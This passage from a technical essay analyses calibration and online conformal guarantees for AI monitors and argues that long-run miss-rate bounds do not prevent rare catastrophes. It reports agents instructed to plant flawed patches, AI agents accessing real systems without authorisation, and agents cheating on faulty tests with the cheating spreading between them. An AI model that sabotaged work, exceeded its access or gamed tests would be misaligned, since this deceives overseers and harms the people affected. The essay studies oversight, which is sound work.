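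The error is small because calibration error measures absolute differences. A forecast of 0% for an event that occurs 0.0003% of the time is off by 0.0003 percentage points, the same as a forecast of 50% for an event that occurs 50.0003% of the time. But an operator who relies on the 0% forecast would conclude that a real danger does not exist.

Correcting the number doesn't make the forecasts much more useful. A forecaster who says 0.0003% in every round has a calibration error of zero, but gives the operator no way to tell the three dangerous rounds from the rest. Dawid noted that someone who always states the long-run frequency of rain is well calibrated. *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (2026) likewise points out that a constant forecast can be calibrated while losing all the original model's ability to separate cases. Dagan and colleagues give the example of a period in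 which it rains every day in the first half and never in the second. Forecasting 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is forecasting 100% in the first half and 0% in the second, but only the second forecast separates rainy days from dry ones.

Tiny probabilities are also hard to check. If the true risk is one in a million per round and rounds are independent, there is a 37% chance of seeing no event in a million rounds. If the risk is three in a million, that chance is 5%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than one in a million needs about 3 million rounds without an event. If one event occurs, the operator needs about 4.7 million rounds in total.

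Estimating the risk takes longer still. The relative uncertainty of a count of rare events is about one divided by the square root of the count, so estimating a one-in-a-million rate to within about 10% takes around 100 events, or 100 million rounds. The same calculation applies to direct tests of language models for rare failures. These figures count only the rounds with a one-in-a-million forecast. If a monitor assigns that forecast to 1% of actions, it must review about 300 million actions to collect 3 million such rounds.

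### What calibration offers a decision-maker

The best argument for calibration is that people can act on calibrated forecasts without knowing how the forecaster produced them. Foster and Hart imagine travellers arriving in an unfamiliar city. If the local forecasts are calibrated, a traveller who hates getting wet can carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%, and one who minds less can wait for 99%. Neither has to learn what "70%" means in that city, and the forecaster doesn't have to know either traveller's threshold.

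A good average score doesn't offer the same protection. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an event occurs in half of all rounds, and a forecaster always states 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time. The mean squared error is 0.2, better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. But someone choosing between two bets at nine-to-one odds earns 0.3 per round by following these forecasts and 0.4 by always assuming 50%.

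Calibration rules out such losses in the long run. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a decision-maker whose utility in each round lies between −1 and 1, and who always takes the action that would be best if the stated probability were correct. They compare the result with acting in every round on the event's overall frequency, which nobody knows until the end. For any sequence of yes/no events and any forecasts,

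total utility lost by following the forecasts ≤ 4 × cumulative calibration error.

If the calibration error grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round falls to zero or below for any decision-maker whose utilities are within that range.

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, use a stricter comparison, between a decision-maker who trusts the forecasts and one who knows the actual frequency behind each stated probability. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the one who trusts the forecasts loses at most twice the calibration error. Suppose the forecast is p in a group of rounds and the actual frequency is q. Changing the probability from p to q changes the average payoff of any action by at most |p − q|, so the best action at p is at most 2|p − q| worse at q than the best action at q. Adding this up over all rounds gives twice the calibration error.

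The actual loss is often smaller, because many errors don't affect the decision. In Hu and Wu's example, it rains on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 80% of the days with a 60% forecast. The average calibration error is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is 50% or above loses nothing. Hu and Wu use this to build a forecaster whose average decision loss, for every task with payoffs between 0 and 1, is at most of order log T/√T. No forecaster can guarantee that calibration error shrinks this fast.

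All these results depend on a limit to the loss from any one decision. Hu and Wu restrict payoffs to the range from 0 to 1 for convenience. If losses instead range from 0 to L, the bound scales in proportion, to 2L times the cumulative calibration error.

Suppose that blocking an action incurs a loss of 1 and letting a catastrophic one through incurs a loss of 1,000,000. An operator should then block any action whose risk exceeds one in a million. An operator who follows the always-zero forecaster blocks nothing, so three catastrophes in a million actions produce a loss of 3,000,000. An operator who acted on the true frequency of three in a million would block every action, for a loss of 1,000,000. Following the forecasts therefore adds 2,000,000 to the loss, well within the 6,000,000 that the theorem allows.

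At a calibration error of 10,000, Hart's bound for a million rounds, the theorem permits as much extra loss as 20,000 catastrophes would cause. Keeping the extra loss below that of one catastrophe would require a cumulative error of less than 1/2, which no forecaster can guarantee on every sequence because Ji and Gu's lower bound is 58. If the operator cannot assign a finite loss to a catastrophe, L is infinite and the theorem gives no limit.

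## Long-run guarantees applied to AI agents and monitors

Prediction sets and probability forecasts describe what may happen, and an operator still has to turn them into decisions. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply an update rule like ACI's directly to the decisions. Their method needs one number, λ, that sets how cautiously a system acts. For a monitor, λ could run from 0, where it blocks nothing, to 1, where it blocks everything. Each decision has a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and the operator picks a target α for the average loss. After every step the controller sets

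λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss(t) − α),

where η is the step size. Caution rises after a miss and falls slightly after a safe step. (Lekeufack and colleagues mostly define λ as boldness, which reverses the signs.)

The proof again uses a telescoping sum. Adding up the updates gives

total loss after t steps = αt + (λ(t+1) − λ(1))/η,

so a ceiling on λ is also a ceiling on the total loss. The ceiling comes from an assumption called eventual safety. There must be a level, λ_safe, such that if λ stays at or above it for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most α. The K steps allow for systems that cannot stop at once, such as a moving robot. Since each step changes λ by less than η, λ can climb at most Kη above the safe level before the losses subside. On any sequence of events, therefore,

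average loss after t steps ≤ α + ((λ_safe − λ(1))/η + K)/t.

In the running example, suppose a blocked action never does harm, so λ_safe = 1 and K = 1, and let η = 0.01. A miss then raises λ by 0.00999, and every other action lowers it by 0.00001. If λ starts at 0, the bound allows 1,000 + 100 + 1 = 1,101 misses in a million actions. Starting at full caution (λ = 1) would remove the 100 from the bound.

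The bound's two main assumptions are that a safe fallback action exists and that the controller observes the loss from each step, which it needs to make its next update. Prediction sets always have a safe fallback, because the full set always contains the true outcome, but Lekeufack and colleagues note that finding one for other decisions takes knowledge of the domain.

### A robot in a crowd

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated robot crossing a busy area, using pedestrian movements from one video in the Stanford Drone Dataset. A model predicted where people would walk, and λ determined how much weight the robot's planner gave to keeping away from them. The target was an average distance of at least 2 metres to the nearest person. They compared the controller with planners that had fixed settings and with a planner that used ACI to put prediction sets around the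 pedestrians' future positions and steered around those sets.

| Planner | Time to goal | Collision | Closest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | yes | 0.16 m | 4.1 m |
| ACI, three step sizes | 24.7–27.2 s | yes | 0.08–0.80 m | 4.6–5.2 m |
| Controller, smallest step size | 20.0 s | yes | 0.61 m | 3.3 m |
| Controller, three larger step sizes | 16.2–17.4 s | no | 1.12–1.27 m | 3.6–4.0 m |
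| Always cautious | never arrived | no | 2.27 m | 6.3 m |

With large enough steps, the controller was both faster and safer than ACI. ACI enlarged its prediction sets after a wrong forecast even if the pedestrian was far from the robot's route, whereas the controller reacted only to people who came close. Sometimes ACI's sets left no free path and the robot stood still, which was not a safe fallback in a moving crowd because pedestrians walked into it.

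The target did not separate safe runs from unsafe ones, because every planner in the table kept an average distance well above 2 metres, including the one that ignored people and collided. The controller avoided collisions only when its steps were large enough for it to react during a single encounter. The theorem does not guarantee that it will react in time, because it limits only the average.

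The controller also kept to its targets in two other simulations. In one, it set the speed of a conveyor belt from which a robot picked items, with a target of at most 5% failed grasps. Over 1,000 runs, it did about as well as a method given the right speed in advance. In the other, it traded a simulated stock with a limit of 25% on yearly losses, and it stayed within the limit even when its price forecasts were worse than no forecast. To satisfy the theorem, Lekeufack and colleagues capped the loss counted for any single trade, so a crash beyond the cap would have had no extra effect on λ.

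### Weaker models overseeing a stronger agent

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use the same rule to let weaker AI models restrain a stronger one. At each step, the stronger agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility, U. One of the candidates is always a fallback action. Each overseer then scores all the candidates. An action's penalty, Δ, is the total difference between its scores and the fallback's scores, added up over the overseers. The system takes the action with the highest value of

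U − λΔ.

At λ = 0 the overseers have no influence. As λ grows, an action needs a larger utility advantage to offset its penalty, and at some level, λ̄, the system always chooses the fallback. This only requires the overseers' scores to differ between the fallback and other actions, so the overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do.

If the fallback never causes a loss, every other action has a penalty above zero, and the numbers of possible situations and actions are finite, Overman and Bayati prove that

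average loss up to step t ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ(0))/η + 1)/(t + 1),

where the count of steps starts at 0. This holds on any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary picks.

The size of λ̄ depends on the overseers. If no action's utility exceeds the fallback's by more than B, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ, then B/κ is a sufficient level of caution. With B = 1, η = 0.3 and λ starting at 0, the bound allows about 8 losses beyond the target if κ is 0.5. If κ is 0.01, because the overseers barely distinguish harmful actions from the fallback, it allows 334. If a harmful action has no penalty, no level of λ is certain to exclude it.

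Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 coding tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues with automated tests. For each task, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three candidate patches with different amounts of effort. The least thorough patch served as the fallback. In about half the tasks, the agent had secret instructions to plant a flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten calls to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers. A loss occurred whenever the system chose a patch with a planted flaw.

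| Setting | Flawed patches chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0 (0%) | 36 (12.0%) |
| Target 1% | 4 (1.3%) | 39 (13.0%) |
| Target 5% | 15 (5.0%) | 43 (14.3%) |
| Target 10% | 29 (9.7%) | 46 (15.3%) |
| Target 25% | 63 (21.0%) | 59 (19.7%) |
| No oversight | 165 (55.0%) | 87 (29.0%) |

The measured rates are close to the targets, but largely because of the update rule. By the telescoping sum, the rate can exceed the target by at most the rise in λ divided by the product of the step size and the number of tasks, however good or bad the overseers are. Overman and Bayati found that the rate tracked the target even with a single overseer, though less precisely. The rate also stayed within about 2 percentage points of the target when the share of sabotaged tasks jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, while an adaptive majority vote overshot substantially.

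The number of solved tasks shows how well the overseers separated good patches from flawed ones. Compared with always choosing the fallback, the 5% target gained 7 solved tasks and let through 15 flawed patches. Even at the 1% target, the flawed patches let through outnumbered the solved tasks gained. The trade-off might look better with an agent that sabotaged its work less often. Limits on the agent's working time also kept all the solution rates below what such models usually achieve.

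The second test used text-based adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels players' choices for ethical violations such as deception or theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five overseers based on Haiku 4.5 each watched for one kind of violation. The fallback was the available choice with the fewest violations, and only violations beyond that minimum counted as losses. In one game, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% gave violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for an agent without oversight. Overman and Bayati attribute the overshoot at the 5% target to the short runs of 100 steps. Oversight reduced performance less here than in the coding tasks. At the 15% target, the agent's average score was 55.5, about the same as the 54.0 without oversight.

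Neither experiment could test a target of 0.1%, which would allow an average of 0.3 flawed patches in 300 tasks. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes because it controls a long-run rate. They see it as a complement to monitors that check individual actions for extreme risks.

### When losses come to light late

In the coding experiment, the researchers knew immediately whether the chosen patch had a planted flaw. A live monitor rarely has such feedback. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) points out that the monitor usually has to rely on an approximate signal, such as the probability of harm from a safety classifier.

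The share of unsafe outputs that a monitor catches depends heavily on the quality of that signal. Schirmer and colleagues calibrated alarms on two collections of harmful conversations. False alarms stayed below the chosen limit on both, but the monitors caught close to 100% of unsafe outputs on one and less than 80% on the other, where the classifier had no training for the task. The problem is worse if the operator uses the same signal to block actions and to record losses, because any harmful action that the classifier rates as safe then counts as a success.

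Overman and Bayati extend their theorem to imperfect feedback. If the feedback errors average out to zero, the bound grows by σ√(2 log(1/δ)/(t + 1)), where σ measures the size of the errors and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With σ = 0.5 and δ = 5%, this adds 0.12 percentage points after a million actions, which is small compared with a target of 5% but larger than a target of 0.1%. Errors in one direction don't average out. If half of all misses go unrecorded, the controller holds the recorded misses near 1,000 while the true number is about 2,000.

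If feedback is late but every loss is reported within D steps, the bound allows up to D additional losses, because the agent may repeat a mistake before it is reported and the controller can respond. A delay of 100 actions has little effect on the average loss over a million actions.

Real delays can be much longer. An OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the model accessed public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patient records. OpenAI says it discovered the access in mid-August, during a review that followed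 a separate incident in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

About eight weeks passed between the access and its discovery. If the million actions in the running example are spread evenly over a year, about 154,000 of them fall within eight weeks. With D = 154,000, the bound allows a miss rate above 15%, so a target of 0.1% has almost no effect on the bound.

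The theorem also assumes that D is a known maximum, and an operator may not have one. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It described these cases in late July, but the search had missed a batch of transcripts, and a wider search found a fourth case. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January 2026. The fourth case therefore became public roughly half a year or more after it happened, and Anthropic might never have found it without the wider search.

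### Asking for the answer instead of deciding

Some monitors get no feedback on their own decisions. For example, a lightweight classifier might handle most inputs and pass the rest to a human or a stronger model, so the true label becomes known only for the inputs it passes on. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation. In each round, its method either outputs a prediction set or asks for the true label, but never both.

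The method starts with a list of candidate thresholds, from very strict ones that give small sets to a loose one that gives the full set. In each round it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability ε, it asks for the label. It then calculates how each threshold would have performed on this case, and divides the result by ε so that the few labelled cases stand in for all the others.
2. Otherwise, it picks a threshold at random, with a strong preference for those with the best estimated record, and outputs the corresponding set.

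A threshold earns a reward only if its set contains the true label, and the reward is larger for stricter thresholds. The user sets a parameter β, which raises the reward for loose thresholds and acts as an approximate coverage target. For T rounds and M candidate thresholds, with ε = T^(−1/3), Skalse and colleagues prove that

expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3).

Requests for a label count as misses in this formula. In a million rounds, T^(1/3) is 100, so the method requests a label in 1% of rounds, or about 10,000 times. The possible shortfall in coverage is also of order 1%, but with the constants included and 32 thresholds, it is 4.7 percentage points. One point comes from the requests, which do no harm if a human takes over in those rounds. The other 3.7 points would amount to about 37,000 real misses, even at the most cautious setting of β = 1, while the operator in the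 running example accepts only 1,000. Reducing the total possible shortfall to 0.1 percentage points would take about 105 billion rounds.

A better algorithm would not avoid this problem entirely. The method's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best fixed threshold, grows in proportion to T^(2/3), and Skalse and colleagues show that no method can make it grow more slowly in this setting. They also prove that choosing when to ask, instead of asking at random, does not improve the worst-case guarantee.

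The guarantee assumes that any adversary chooses the entire data stream in advance. The adversary may know the classifier, the algorithm and the coverage target, but cannot react to what the monitor does. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover attackers who rewrite a request after the monitor blocks it, or ordinary agents whose next action depends on whether the last one went through.

Skalse and colleagues tested the method on prompts to language models, using a classifier that sorted them into one safe category and 13 risk categories. The classifier, trained only on ordinary prompts, was right on 78.5% of 8,584 ordinary test prompts and 59.1% of 6,404 adversarial ones, which disguised the same kinds of request. The method obtained labels for about 5% of the prompts in each stream.

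Coverage stayed above the theoretical minimum on both streams, though the adversarial prompts required larger sets. With β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, the sets contained the true category for 72.1% of adversarial prompts, while the theorem guaranteed about 48%. The sets averaged three of the 14 categories. ACI, which received the label after every round, achieved the same coverage with smaller sets, but the difference was modest given that it had about 20 times as many labels. The adversarial prompts came from an existing dataset, so the test did not include an attacker who adapts to the monitor.

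### Misses that nobody checks

Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, show that an operator who sees the outcomes of only some decisions cannot conclude from the data that the rest went equally well. They study forecasts for many units over time, such as stocks or households, where the true outcome sometimes never arrives. Misses in those rounds "leave no trace", as they put it.

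Let π be the probability that an outcome is observed and m the miss rate among observed outcomes. Without further assumptions, the overall miss rate can be anywhere from πm to πm + (1 − π). For example, if an operator learns the outcome of 1% of decisions and finds a miss rate of 0.1% among them, the overall miss rate could be as low as 0.001% or as high as 99.001%.

Random checks solve this problem for average coverage. If the chance of checking a decision does not depend on whether it was a miss, the checked decisions are representative of the others. Under this condition, Tu and Giesecke prove that a variant of ACI has long-run coverage over all rounds. They must also assume that the method's widest set seldom misses, because that set does not contain every possible outcome.

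Suppose that a monitor uses ordinary ACI with γ = 0.005, that blocking everything always prevents misses, and that people review a random 1% of a million decisions. The telescoping sum then limits the misses that reviewers find to about 11.2 on average. Each represents 100 misses among all the decisions, so the expected total is at most about 1,120. This limit is far lower than the 37,000 above, partly because Skalse and colleagues derive their coverage limit from a guarantee on regret, which also rewards small sets.

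These checks protect the average but would probably miss the worst cases. If all ten catastrophic actions went through, a random 1% sample would have a 9.6% chance of including at least one of them.

Tu and Giesecke tested their method on three real datasets, revealing the outcomes in a random 20% of rounds. With a target of 90%, average coverage over all rounds was between 92.5% and 93.5%. The method also worked in simulations where the chance of seeing an outcome depended on the outcome itself, though the theorem does not cover such cases. This dependence could be strong for AI agents, because users quickly notice harm that disrupts a service but may not notice unauthorised access to files.

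### Agents that read one another's answers

Feedback matters most when a system's behaviour changes after calibration. In a team of AI agents, the other agents can cause such a change. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* tested four language models on multiple-choice questions and found that coverage fell from 90% when the models answered alone to 74% when the other agents all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell further, to 70%, in a test with six models and seven types of task.

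The combined predictor's overall coverage was still 76%, but its coverage fell from 87% to 47% on a group of questions where the models had little confidence. Coverage also differed widely between models when each had its own threshold, staying at 90% for one and falling to 61% for another.

Recalibrating on answers that the models gave under the same influence brought average coverage back to 90%, but mainly by making the sets larger. The act-or-escalate safeguard acts only when a single answer remains in the set, so the share of questions on which it acted alone fell from 44.6% before any influence to 3.6% after recalibration. For this to work, the operator would also need to know in advance what kind of influence to expect.

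An online method such as ACI would not need this information, since it would widen its sets after enough misses. But it would need feedback on those misses, and in the meantime the agents could act on wrong answers. A test before deployment can at least identify the vulnerable models. The share of questions on which a model abandoned its own answer to match the others predicted its loss of coverage much better than its accuracy or confidence when working alone.

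## Why a limit on the frequency of misses does not limit catastrophes

The argument that a long-run guarantee protects against catastrophes has two premises and two conclusions:

1. The method holds the miss rate near α on any sequence of actions.
2. Every catastrophic action that the monitor lets through is a miss.
3. Catastrophic actions therefore get through at a rate of at most about α.
4. The danger of a catastrophe is therefore under control.

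The first premise is a theorem if the operator learns of every miss and always has a safe fallback. The second is true by definition for a monitor that controls harm, as long as the catastrophe comes from one action rather than many steps that each look harmless. There cannot be more catastrophic misses than misses, so the limit that Gibbs and Candès prove for the number of misses also limits the rate of catastrophes.

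A limit on the frequency of misses does not show that the danger is under control. In the running example, the limit allows about 1,000 misses and only ten actions are catastrophic, so a monitor could miss all ten and stay within the limit. If it made no other mistakes, it would handle 99.999% of actions correctly, and its miss rate would be a hundredth of the target. To guarantee that the monitor stops even one of the ten, the limit would have to be nine misses or fewer.

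How many of the ten catastrophic actions get through depends on which harmful actions the monitor misses. Suppose 2,000 of the million actions are harmful and 1,000 of those get through. If severity has no effect on the danger score, each catastrophic action has a 50% chance of getting through, and the chance of stopping all ten is about 0.1%. The monitor will do better if the worst actions are the easiest to recognise, and worse if an attacker disguises them, but the theorem gives the same limit on the frequency of misses in every case.

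People often mistake an average guarantee for a promise about an individual case. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that some applied papers wrongly call average coverage "personalized". *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) warns that hospitals that calibrate a model only once can get "an unjustified sense of safety". In its test on images of colon tissue, with a coverage target of 90%, coverage fell below 85% for 19% of the ten-image calibration sets.

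### A monitor that blocks nothing

If an operator ignores minor harms and counts only catastrophes as losses, a monitor that blocks nothing can still meet the target if catastrophes are rare enough. For example, ten catastrophes in a million actions is a rate of 0.001%, one hundredth of the 0.1% target.

A controller that adjusts its caution after each loss would drift towards this behaviour. The monitor's caution, λ, runs from 0 (block nothing) to 1 (block everything), with a step size of 0.01. As in Overman and Bayati's coding experiment, λ stops at 0 instead of going negative. Each action without a catastrophe lowers λ by 0.00001, so even if the monitor starts at full caution, λ reaches 0 after 100,000 such actions. A catastrophe then raises it to 0.00999, less than 1% of full caution, and 999 safe actions bring it back to 0. If the ten catastrophes are far apart, the monitor blocks nothing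 for about 99% of the remaining 900,000 actions.

The controller is working as designed. Its target permits one catastrophe per 1,000 actions, so when the actual rate is one per 100,000, the controller can become less cautious and still meet the target.

A monitor that blocks nothing can serve as a baseline for checking any claim that an agent is safe. Liu and colleagues use a similar baseline, a predictor that ignores the data, when they test coverage measures. If the monitor that blocks nothing also meets the target, then meeting it is no evidence that the real monitor prevents catastrophes.

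### From the risk of one action to the risk of a deployment

When even one catastrophe is unacceptable, what matters is the chance of at least one. If each of n actions independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table shows it for a million actions.

| Risk per action | Average number of catastrophes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | almost 100% |
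| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |

If each action has a one-in-a-million risk of causing a catastrophe, a catastrophe is more likely than not over a million actions. Keeping the total risk below 1% requires a risk per action of about one in 100 million, which is 100,000 times smaller than the 0.1% target.

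*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) builds this distinction into its definition of success. It assigns each step a probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole sequence. This holds even if the steps are not independent, because each probability is conditional on the past.

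Most online learning theory has the weaker aim of making the average regret per step approach zero. Suppose each of the T actions in a deployment has a 1/√T risk of catastrophe. The average risk per action approaches zero as T grows, but the expected number of catastrophes is √T, which grows without limit. With a million actions, the risk per action is 0.1% and the expected number of catastrophes is 1,000. For the total risk to approach zero, the risk per action has to shrink faster than 1/T. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), states the aim as a total chance of catastrophe that goes to zero, "not just the average".

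*CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a model for monitoring AI risk, shows how strict the requirement becomes. It divides a permitted failure probability, δ, equally among three components of risk and T time steps, so each component is allowed δ/(3T) per step. With δ = 1% and a million steps, this is about one in 300 million. The calibration error of the system's probability forecasts must also be no larger than this. The total failure probability then stays within δ regardless of how the failures depend on one another, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

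Aviation regulators define rare failures by their expected number over a whole fleet. Under the US regulation *14 C.F.R. § 25.4*, a failure is "extremely remote" if it is not expected to occur in any one aircraft's lifetime but may occur a few times over the lives of all aircraft of that type. Engineers also use hourly rates, which are useful here because regulators can relate them to a tolerable total number of failures. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers how to calculate an average probability per flight hour.

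AI developers could derive their targets in the same way, but they would have to include every deployment that shares the risk. If 100 operators each run a million actions, and each action has a one in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe, then each operator has a 1% chance of a catastrophe. The chance that at least one operator has one is again 63%.

### When a catastrophe ends the sequence

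Long-run guarantees rely on later successes to make up for each miss. If a miss destroys the company or the system that the monitor protects, those successes never happen.

The average can look excellent even after a catastrophe. Suppose the monitor's first miss, at action 500,000, is a catastrophe that ends the deployment. The final miss rate is one in 500,000, which is 500 times lower than the target.

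Plaut and colleagues argue that nearly all of learning theory relies on the assumption that no single mistake is too harmful. In some models, actions have no permanent effects, while in others the learner returns to a starting state after each episode. Even where an action can affect later inputs, the usual measure of regret compares the learner with the best policy on the same sequence of inputs. If an agent deletes a firm's database on the first day, the comparison policy also has to work without it from the second day on, so the lasting damage doesn't count as regret.

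### Failures that come together

The figure of 63% assumes that failures are independent. Suppose instead that they come in independent batches of ten but still average one failure per million actions. About 90% of million-action runs then have no failures, compared with 37% when individual failures are independent. But the runs that do have failures average 10.5 instead of 1.6.

Whether clustering makes failures more harmful depends on the type of harm. If a single failure is as bad as it can get, clustering helps, because it lowers the chance of at least one failure from 63% to 9.5%. If the damage accumulates, clustering can turn a manageable problem into a catastrophe. A security team that can contain one break-in at a time may be unable to contain ten at once. Clustering also makes a record without failures less reassuring, since most runs will have none even when the average failure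 rate has not improved.

AI agents that work together can produce such clusters. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests, and agents could stop and explain the problem instead. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

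To isolate the cause, Vaid also planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for the model GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Cheating could spread even when a reviewer caught it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, a miss rate of about 0.6%, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

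Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the other 191 were free to choose. Of the free agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of free agents who cheated reached 30% after three rounds. That is about 57 agents per network, compared with about four if the rate had been 2% throughout. Warnings kept the share at 12%.

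These experiments show that violations can spread, but they don't measure how often that would happen in practice. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and no agent in the large networks cheated on a second problem. Evidence from real deployments is thinner. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which misbehaviour seems to have spread through a swarm of OpenAI agents via a message board. It adds that the strength of this effect is unclear, because agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

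### Choosing a much smaller target

Choosing a far smaller α would not rule out a single miss. If α were one in 100 million, the permitted average would be 0.01 misses in a million actions, but on arbitrary sequences ACI's guarantee also includes a constant that does not shrink with α. Even if the method starts at the target level, the limit on misses over T actions is αT + 1 + α/γ.

That miss could be a catastrophe, and only a miss can show that ACI was too lenient. With γ = 0.005, the miss lowers the working level by about 0.005, and each success raises it by only 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The monitor therefore blocks everything for the next 100 million actions, which in effect shuts down the agent after its first catastrophe.

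Overman and Bayati's controller can rule out the first loss if it starts one step above full caution, at λ(0) = λ̄ + η. Their bound on the total loss after n actions is then αn, which is less than one for the first 1/α actions. But λ takes 1/α actions to fall to λ̄, and the system chooses only the fallback until then, so the controller guarantees zero losses only while the agent can do nothing else. This period lasts about 1,000 actions if α is 0.1%, and the whole running example if α is one in a million.

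A lower target miss rate can still make a monitor safer in practice, though the monitor will also block more harmless actions. How much safer it becomes depends on how well its scores separate catastrophic actions from harmless ones, and the theorem does not assume that they do.

### Limiting expected harm

Another reply is to limit expected harm instead of the number of misses, since some errors do more harm than others. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who considers psoriasis the more likely diagnosis but may still be right to act as if the patient had melanoma, because missing melanoma would be much worse.

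The controllers accept any loss between 0 and 1, so an operator could count a catastrophe as 1 and a lesser harm as 0.001. Ten catastrophes and 990 lesser harms would then add up to a loss of 10.99. But a target average loss of 0.1% still permits a total loss of 1,000 in a million actions, which could be 1,000 catastrophes. Keeping the total below one catastrophe would require a target below one in a million, and at that level the same constant in the bound still allows a loss of 1. Weighting penalizes the worst errors more heavily, but the guarantee still limits only the average loss and does not rule out a single catastrophe.

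Expected harm also does not reflect whether failures cluster. Failures that occur independently and failures that occur in batches of ten have the same expected harm if both average one failure per million actions. The batches are still worse for an operator who could recover from one or two failures but not from ten at once.

### One safeguard among several

A third reply is that nobody should rely on a single monitor. Aviation and nuclear power use several layers of protection, called defence in depth.

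The benefit of layering safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in 10 billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is still 10%. They also examined seven AI safety techniques for seven general failure modes, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them.

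In the running example, the first monitor could miss all ten catastrophic actions and still meet its long-run guarantee, so the guarantee alone only justifies using a miss rate of 100% in this multiplication. At that rate, if a second monitor independently misses 10% of catastrophic actions, there is still a 65% chance that at least one of the ten gets past both. Reducing that chance to about 1% would take three independent monitors of that quality in addition to the first. The first monitor may also catch many catastrophic actions, but an operator would have to test it on such actions to know.

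Independence is hard to achieve with AI monitors. In the experiments in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents based on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%, so the second agent added little protection. Failures were also correlated when the agents never saw each other's output, so one agent's mistakes cannot have caused the other's. Using models from different vendors weakened the correlation but did not remove it. These failures were ordinary, and catastrophic failures could be more correlated or less correlated.

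Other research suggests that changing vendors is not enough. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. If this also holds for monitors, replacing weak monitors with stronger ones could make each monitor fail less often but make the remaining failures more likely to coincide.

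## Coverage for groups, periods and single cases

A limit on the total number of misses does not restrict which actions the monitor misses. An operator could therefore ask for a stronger guarantee, such as a low miss rate for each kind of action, each period, or even every single action. Some of these guarantees are impossible, and others require more data on catastrophes than most operators will have.

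The strictest version is conditional coverage for each individual input, where the input is everything the monitor can see about a case before it decides. For practically every input x, and for every source that the data might come from, it requires

P(the prediction set contains the true answer, given input x) ≥ 1 − α.

Marginal coverage sets the same limit only for the average over all inputs.

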